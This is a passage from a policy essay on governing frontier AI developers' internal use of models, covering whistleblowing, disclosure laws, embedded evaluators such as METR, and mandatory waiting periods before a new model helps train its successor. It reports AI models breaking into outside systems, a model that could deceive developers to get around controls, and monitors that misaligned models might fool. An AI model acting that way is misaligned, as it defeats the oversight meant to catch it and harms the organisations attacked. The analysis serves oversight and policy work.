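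Safety staff can influence a company's decisions only if executives listen to them. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In that case, people inside the company had seen the problem early enough but couldn't make anyone act on it.

### Letters, resignations and whistleblowers

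On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their appeal to the government fits the common view among executives that no company can slow down alone. Two months later the government responded to the year's incidents with an accord that left the companies to police themselves.

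The letter may have had more influence inside the companies. Amodei called for a slowdown six weeks later, in an essay with almost the same title. But by then OpenAI's models had attacked another company and OpenAI had paused some of its training, so it is hard to say how much the signatures contributed.

The autumn resignations attracted more public attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui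 linked the discussion to resignations, warnings from former researchers and new disclosures about security failures. Departures were therefore probably one influence among several.

Employees who want to warn people without resigning need protection. Anthropic promises to let staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement agreements won't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports and could notice if the public version was misleading.

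These channels are for reporting that the company has broken its rules, so someone who thinks the rules themselves are too weak has no breach to report. For example, if Anthropic crossed the accelerated-research threshold, published its report, got its outside review and continued, it would have fully complied with its rules. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. But as enacted it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so a researcher who trains models and sees something alarming might not qualify.

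On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving. A researcher who resigns stops contributing to a race they consider dangerous, and former employees can speak more freely. Careful employees who stay may also make a company look more trustworthy than its decisions justify.

The argument for staying at an AI company is that the early decisions are made there. Staff can read documents the public can't, design the tests and pause a suspicious job. If the most cautious people leave, less cautious colleagues will respond to the alerts. Employees who stay can also speak publicly about the risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% while working there. The employees who told journalists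 in November about models that were hard to control could do so because they were still close to the work.

Whether an employee should stay or leave probably depends on the job and the timing. Someone who mainly makes models more capable has less reason to stay than someone with the authority to stop a training run. Companies compete hard for researchers now, so a wave of resignations would hurt them. Once AI can do nearly all of the research, resignations will hardly slow a company down. Employees who want to win better rules by threatening to leave should therefore do so early. People who oversee the AI may become more important as it does more of the work, provided that executives still give them the power to intervene.

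### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed they could make the whole industry safer by competing in it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". If a company publishes its safety methods, others can copy them. If its responsible practices attract the best researchers, rivals have to match those practices or lose people. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits did, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

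There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements a month later. Amodei points out that the White House accord also recommends such steps. The practices did spread, but we don't know what other companies would have done without Anthropic's example, especially after a summer of embarrassing incidents.

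The main difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the field. Critics think Anthropic has got this balance wrong. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The organisers cited the abandoned pledge to pause.

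That pledge is the hardest case for Amodei's argument. Publishing a policy or admitting a few evaluators is relatively easy for a company and can help it recruit. Giving up months of progress is a large sacrifice, and rivals benefit if they don't do the same. Anthropic kept its pledge for more than two years, then dropped it because it expected competitors to carry on. The race to the top seems to work for measures that companies can easily copy, but it has been much weaker for measures that would slow them down.

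Companies have still accepted some costly delays on their own. OpenAI lost weeks of training in August and September, and Anthropic postponed its next big training run in November. But these delays were temporary, and the companies chose how long they lasted. A longer delay would probably need an agreement between rivals, which is difficult and may be legally risky. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

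### Quick to start, easy to change

Company rules take far less time to put in place than any other intervention. OpenAI stopped some research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face attack. A law requiring the same thing might have taken years to pass.

The earlier example of early and late scenarios gives a rough idea of what this speed is worth. In that example, an immediate intervention was worth 1.4, and an equally strong one with a three-year lead time was worth 0.5. Suppose the slower intervention is a law that is certain to pass and that everyone obeys. An immediate company rule of the same strength is then worth more than the law if it has at least a 36% chance (0.5 divided by 1.4) of still holding when somebody needs it. If effort achieves the same in early and late scenarios, the rule needs a 70% chance.

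So a rule doesn't have to be very dependable to be worth adopting while a law is on its way. But these calculations overstate the value of company rules, because a company is most likely to abandon a rule when obeying it would be expensive, which is often when the rule matters most. A rule that a company follows nine times out of ten is of little use if the exception is the decision to let AI take over its research.

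Company rules would be worth having even if AI changed the economy before it took over research. Developers would still have to contain their models and secure their weights, and governments would have more time to turn the best rules into law. If the key decisions come first, company rules may be the only ones in force when developers make those decisions, so it would help to make the rules harder to change. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. It could instead require several months' notice before weakening a safeguard, or let the Trust veto the change. The board could adopt either rule without waiting for Congress, although a later board could remove it.

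## Required disclosure and independent evaluators

Frontier developers can rewrite their own rules and largely decide how much outsiders know about them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have responded by requiring developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If these measures work, they do so by giving someone information that leads to a different decision, since none of them stops a developer from using a model.

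### From a fact to a decision

For a fact to influence a decision, someone has to record it, it has to reach a person with the power to act on it while the decision is still open, and that person has to act. Each of these steps failed at least once in 2026.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later searched about 141,000 test records, announced three similar incidents on 30 July and missed this one. Staff found it only after they came across more records in August that the search had overlooked. Until then, no law could have made Anthropic report the incident, because the company didn't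 know about it.

A company may also know about an incident and not report it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents companies must report.

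Good information can arrive late or be ignored. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model, Mythos Preview, for ten weeks. At OpenAI, warnings about the company's models reached executives in time, but the executives reportedly dismissed them and didn't act.

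Because all the steps have to succeed, their probabilities multiply. Suppose reports arrive in time only 20% of the time, and the other three steps each work 90% of the time. The whole process then works about 15% of the time. Making the other three steps perfect would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the chance of arriving in time would raise it to 29%. More detailed reports therefore help little if the main problem is that they arrive late or that their readers can't act on them.

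Disclosure can also change behaviour before anyone reads the report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that found employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. Charnock and colleagues also expect companies to compete to look responsible. But companies will be more careful only about what they have to report.

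### What the laws require about internal models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical requirements for internal use. The EU's AI Act instead sets general duties for the most capable models, and developers can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. This table combines the legal texts with Kwon and Casper's analysis in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

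| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who must report on internal models | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, if the model has some connection to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
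| What triggers the duty | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Putting a model on the market; lawyers dispute whether internal use counts |
| Regular report | Confidential summary of those assessments | The same | Safety framework, plus a detailed report on each marketed model |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
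| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months | When the model or its risks change materially |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

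Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". One company might consider use extensive from the day it gives a model to all its staff, and another only once the model is writing most of its training code. Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no obvious moment when an experiment becomes routine use.

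The bigger problem is that the summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could hand most of its research to a model, conclude that the risk of such an incident was low, and send California a summary that left out how much of the research the model was doing. The developer would have complied with the law, but the state wouldn't know about the decision to hand over the research, which is the one that matters most if the early decisions are decisive.

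SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. When a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone, the escape generally counts only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and did so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the break-ins of 2026 could fall outside this definition.

Officials have few ways to check what they receive. Both states ask for summaries without the underlying test data or incident logs, and neither law provides for independent verification. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban can be enforced only if someone discovers that a statement is false or misleading. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data.

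The developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day, while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure.

Quarterly reports would often come too late for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six weeks after giving it to staff. If a company reports every thirteen weeks and starts using a model internally at a random point between reports, there is a 46% chance (6 divided by 13) that the next report is due within six weeks. More often than not, officials would therefore learn about the model from the news before they received the report.

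California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the state's revenue threshold, and a smaller percentage for larger companies. The EU's maximum is at least fifteen times as large relative to revenue. Even so, a fine for failing to file a report may cost a company less than delaying its research by a week.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a fine if a developer breaks its own published safety framework, so the company rules discussed earlier have some legal force. But a developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why.

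These laws are modest partly because stricter ones failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that those enacted mostly resemble what companies already did. Illinois has also enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A US Senate bill described in Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure.

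### Whether the AI Act reaches a model nobody sells

The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which combine a model with the tools and software around it. The Act covers companies that put a system into service in the EU, including "for own use", but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. At first sight, the Act would not cover a model that a company keeps to itself.

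Kwon and Casper think most such models are covered anyway. Under Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. A company that uses a model for research normally connects it to code, tools and computers, which would make it part of a system.

However, the same recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That favours covering frontier models, although recitals only help courts interpret an EU law and can't create duties by themselves.

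Opponents can also point to two exceptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is put on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes systems and models made and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper reply that a company that already relies on a model for its daily work has put it into service, and that building a commercial successor isn't purely scientific. Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and regards the question as open and the scientific exception as particularly complicated.

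It is harder to argue that the EU AI Act covers a model when a company uses it internally outside the EU. Pistillo considers whether the Act could apply because the company using a system is in the EU or because people there use its output. If staff in San Francisco use a model to write training code, its output may not obviously reach Europe. A court might accept that a successor model later sold in Europe counts as that output, but regulators shouldn't rely on this argument.

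Even if the dispute were settled in favour of covering internal models, EU officials would mainly receive the developer's safety framework, which the Code describes as a high-level account of its processes. The detailed report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities, is due only when the developer puts the model on the market. The EU would also need to require this report earlier if it wanted to know what a model could do before the developer used it to build the next one.

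### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific four-part report. Their proposal covers any model that does important work for its developer, such as AI research, testing or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible because a model sold to the public can help build its successor just as well as a secret one.

- **Capabilities:** how the model compares with the company's public ones, its scores on tests relevant to AI research, and how much of the company's internal AI use goes to it.
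- **Usage:** which tasks it does, how long it normally works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, whether anyone has tried to make it fool the monitors, and how it does on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, how staff report problems, and what the company plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour.

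The part on usage is the most useful for understanding early decisions. If the share of training changes that a human expert reviews falls from 80% to 20% in six months, officials can see that the developer is handing over its research to AI. Test scores are less informative because the best models are approaching the maximum on some of the relevant tests. The review figure can also mislead, since a company could have people glance at every change and report 100%, so Charnock and colleagues also ask how the experts review the changes.

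They suggest reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Maheshwari and colleagues would instead have a developer explain in writing why it is safe to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, whenever it starts using one. Their single format is meant to satisfy all three legal regimes, which would save some paperwork.

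Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring firms to tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal on 26 October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with AI developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had already included such disclosure in a broader plan in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for confidential reports on the automation of research every quarter and whenever something material changes. The government would use them to keep its safety standards and reviews up to date. Developers would also have to hire accredited private verifiers, who would work under government supervision. Requiring both kinds of report is better than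 requiring quarterly reports alone, but somebody still has to define a material change. If the government did so, for example by naming a fall in human review or the first use of a new model for training, companies would have less room to decide that nothing important had happened.

Others want more of this information to be public. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours publishing trends in research automation and giving only some particularly sensitive facts to the government alone. Public reports let independent researchers find mistakes and let voters pressure officials who do nothing. Confidential reports can contain more, but they help only if a few officials read them and care. It seems best to publish the general trends and give the government the details confidentially.

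### The costs of disclosure

Anthropic objects to publishing mainly because doing so might help rivals, and it gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's November assessment. Charnock and colleagues add that competitors might learn about a new training run long before release. Competitors might also automate their own research faster if they saw a rival shifting computing power towards internal use. Public disclosure could then intensify the race that people hope it will help control.

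Companies can reduce this problem by publishing averages or trends instead of exact amounts, by delaying publication, or by giving details only to officials and evaluators. Delay works poorly when a decision can't be undone, because people who might object may learn of it too late. It works better for confidential information about methods, which officials seldom need published.

Disclosing details about safeguards also creates a security risk, because a hacker could use the details to get past them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could do the same. This is a good reason to keep private how a monitoring system works, but not whether one exists or how often it fails.

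Paperwork is a smaller burden for companies of this size, although the people who know the models best have to do it. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Difficult tests also take considerable computing power and skill to run properly. Regulators could waste this effort by asking for reports they don't have the staff to read.

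Selective reporting is harder to deal with. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI below a factor of two, but the private version added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but someone who read only the public report would have been more reassured than someone who read both versions.

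Disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Because Anthropic published its incidents and a long risk report, its critics have more to quote than critics of a developer that publishes little. The blog's summary notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its automated filters that it had missed for eleven months. If reporting is voluntary, a company can avoid this embarrassment by not looking hard for problems. A law that applies to every frontier developer reduces the disadvantage, but only if somebody checks that companies that disclose less really have less to disclose.

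### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can do some of that checking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR had begun receiving access close to an employee's. The company said that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access also needs to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

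Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It gives its other evaluators less access and a more limited right to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Four groups bring more kinds of expertise, and one might notice what another missed. But if OpenAI helps define each group's scope, all four scopes could leave out an important question.

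METR's recent work shows how much the terms can vary, even for one evaluator:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal report only | Veto or redact |
| METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Interviews and extensive internal data | Redact anything non-public |
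| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Most of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded evaluators | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR has kept the right to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them. Without that right, a redacted report can look complete. In November, METR used the right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still couldn't see the withheld evidence, but they knew where the gaps were and could discount the conclusions accordingly.

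Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from AI companies, a stricter rule than many auditors follow. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many people at METR.

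Such ties could affect which questions METR's staff ask and how far they trust the answers. They don't show that METR's conclusions are biased, and several of its published conclusions were inconvenient for Anthropic. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them know each other, so strict rules on friendships might leave no qualified evaluators. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would be easier.

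Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. Six evaluators can't read everything a frontier developer produces. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on the company's own models and search tools, or read small samples. They most need the freedom to choose those samples themselves.

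### METR's October review

METR's review of the August risk report shows what an evaluator can find with very little access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to 15 July, including the internal Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it already knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It also argues that if it is wrong about any of this, its monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage.

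Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

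This difference matters more than the agreement. If the risk were low because of alignment training or safeguards, Anthropic might be able to keep it low as its models improved. If it is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as they become more capable, and METR estimates that they are improving about twice as fast as before. In that case, a rating of "low" for July's models is weak evidence about the models Anthropic was using by the time METR published its review on 20 October.

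METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the 186-page public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not yet have the access it gained that month. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but when a company can block reviews, readers can't judge the system by the ones that are published, so removing the veto in later agreements was a substantial improvement.

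### What evaluators can do without a veto

Evaluators have already changed some things at Anthropic. The company found the January break-in because it was gathering records for METR, whose staff had not yet read any of them. Charnock and colleagues describe another case, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses that Anthropic could then fix.

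Independent evaluators can also change what a company claims. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote an updated review based on changes Anthropic planned to make, and expected the new public version to include them in substance (METR, 2026). In November, METR publicly questioned whether the July models were below Anthropic's early warning threshold. This gave investors, journalists and legislators a second opinion on a question only the company had been able to answer.

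None of this shows that an evaluator has stopped a frontier developer from using a model for research. The clearest successes concern incidents, monitoring faults and the wording of reports, which the company also had reasons to correct. If METR concluded that a model was unsafe to use for research, Anthropic could publish the conclusion, disagree and continue. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so comparing METR to a bank regulator is misleading. A bank can't dismiss government examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change.

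How much this weakness matters depends on the kind of problem one expects. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks good if AI safety mainly requires care and excellent operations, but that everyone's prospects look grim if the problems go well beyond that. Evaluators are suited to finding operational faults, such as a gap in monitoring. If nobody knows how to tell whether a very capable model is aligned, evaluators won't know either, though they may be more willing to say so in public.

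Developers disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator could not block a deployment under OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing. Neither company has given its current evaluators that power.

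In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups called voluntary transparency a step forward that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want mandatory independent audits before both internal and external deployment. Under the August plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government could go to court to halt development or internal use if other measures failed. Even a judge who acts quickly would need evidence, and embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders who have it.

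Voluntary evaluation at least started quickly. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September and Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days later, whereas New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Both the evaluators and the law would also be worth having if AI's economic effects came first, because officials would have more time to read the reports and act on them. But if the early decisions are decisive, the evaluators need to see a new model before the company uses it to build another.

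Even without a new law, a developer could promise not to use a new model for AI research until its embedded evaluators had given the board a written opinion. It could also promise to publish the board's reasons if it went ahead against the evaluators' advice. The board would still make the decision, but it would have to consider the evaluators' opinion first. The evaluators would need enough time with the model before the developer used it for research.

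## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

A waiting period would give evaluators time to test a new model before it helps build the next. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would bar frontier developers from using a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could later lengthen the period substantially. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the idea promising but the period too short.

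AI companies have for years used their models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, and Amodei has no objection to that. But Amodei thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor could then do the same. Amodei thinks no company should do this. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these extremes without making regulators decide how much AI involvement is too much. The rule depends only on how capable a model is and how long ago the developer trained it.

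### Anthropic's shorter trial

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) adds that staff can still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the much longer period Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from being used immediately to build the next.

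The company also delayed an earlier decision, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. Parekh notes that they include several of its most senior capability leads. Amodei says the delay helped the company put more people on security, where they have found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

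### What a wait costs

A 60-day wait delays research by much less than 60 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.0 times as fast. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would take them 102 days without AI. With the new model, they would have done it in 51 days, so the wait delays research by nine days for that generation.

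More generally, if the wait lasts W days, and the old and new models multiply the speed of research by s(old) and s(new):

days lost = W × (1 − s(old) / s(new))

The delay to research grows with the gap between the models. If the new model made research 3.0 times as fast as unaided work, the same 60-day wait would delay research by 26 days, and at 6.0 times it would delay it by 43. The delay can never exceed 60 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay research by about two days in the original example.

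These losses add up because each model arrives late and then has to wait as well. Suppose three successive models raise the speed of research from 1.7 to 2.0, then to 3.0, then to 6.0. The waits set the developer back 9, 20 and 30 days, or about two months by the end of the third. If faster research let the developer finish a new model every month, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers about two models behind.

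A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest. If progress is gradual, successive models will be similar in capability and the rule will slow developers very little, so people who doubt that the key decisions come early would give up fairly little by adopting it as a precaution.

### Two months, four months or a few days

The AI Futures Project has tested waiting periods in its own model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) also tested them, using the project's latest takeoff model, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The first two columns of results below come from Lifland, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock.

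| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The figures differ mainly because they measure delays to different events. Superintelligence comes after full automation of research, so by then more models have had to wait and the gaps between models are larger. If the 3.5-month figure is for a 60-day wait, the results are consistent, with the delay growing from two months to 3.5 and then to about four. But the agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation, because both rely on the same group's modelling.

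Lifland also makes generous assumptions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". The 14-day figures assume the wait continues throughout the takeoff, which Anthropic hasn't promised. The results are medians from wide distributions.

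Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is so short because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. The simple example leads to the same conclusion. However many models a developer trains, the total loss in the example can't exceed:

W × ln(final speed / starting speed)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly. Even if research became ten times as fast as when the rule began, a 60-day wait would add at most 138 days of delay.

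Gould and Bostock find that short waits delay superintelligence more per day of waiting than long ones do. Each day of a 14-day wait delays it by 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 days for each day of a 60-day wait. The first few days deprive researchers of the newest model. Later days slow them less because they are already working with an older one.

Delaying a training run has a much smaller effect, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements when the run begins. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the delay substantial because a company may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, even if AI as a whole hardly slows down. American rivals are close behind, and Chinese developers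 usually trail by six to twelve months at most.

None of these estimates includes what testers might find during a wait. If they discovered that a model was untrustworthy, the developer could keep it out of its successor's training, which might matter far more than a few weeks' delay. Fourteen days would give testers a better chance of discovering this than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did, especially if other staff could use the model under close monitoring for work unrelated to AI research. But a fixed period ends whatever the tests find, so someone must also have the power to extend it.

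### Where the rule could fail

Regulators would first have to decide which models count as new. A developer could raise the speed of research from 1.7 to 2.0 through five upgrades of about 3% each, and argue that none of them made the model significantly more capable. If regulators accepted this, the waiting periods would not delay the developer.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. Small upgrades would then add up until one of them triggered the rule. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

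The proposal also covers when the waiting period starts. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while training it. Under annawang's rule, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. This is stricter than Anthropic's trial, which bars only research on capabilities. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

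annawang would start with a wait of ten days and possibly raise it to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together. The developer could continue training the model throughout. If training had to stop too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would pile up and could cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

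Developers could also get around the rule by using small models. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, includes a waiting period but exempts models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, think this exemption could make the wait nearly useless (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Training methods improve so quickly that a new small model may be better than the older, larger models that developers could still use. A developer could then do its research with the small model without waiting.

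Under SB 27, a startup could immediately use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that cover only internal use from "uniform" waits that also cover outside use. A uniform wait would cover the startups, but somebody would have to recognise AI research among millions of customers' requests. A developer could instead withhold the model from all customers until the wait ended, but this would also delay its benefits to them.

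Even a well-drafted rule needs a way to check compliance, because outsiders can't tell which model helped write a piece of training code. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a developer could evade almost any such restriction by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. An auditor therefore needs to account for the developer's computing power, even if the rule doesn't mention it.

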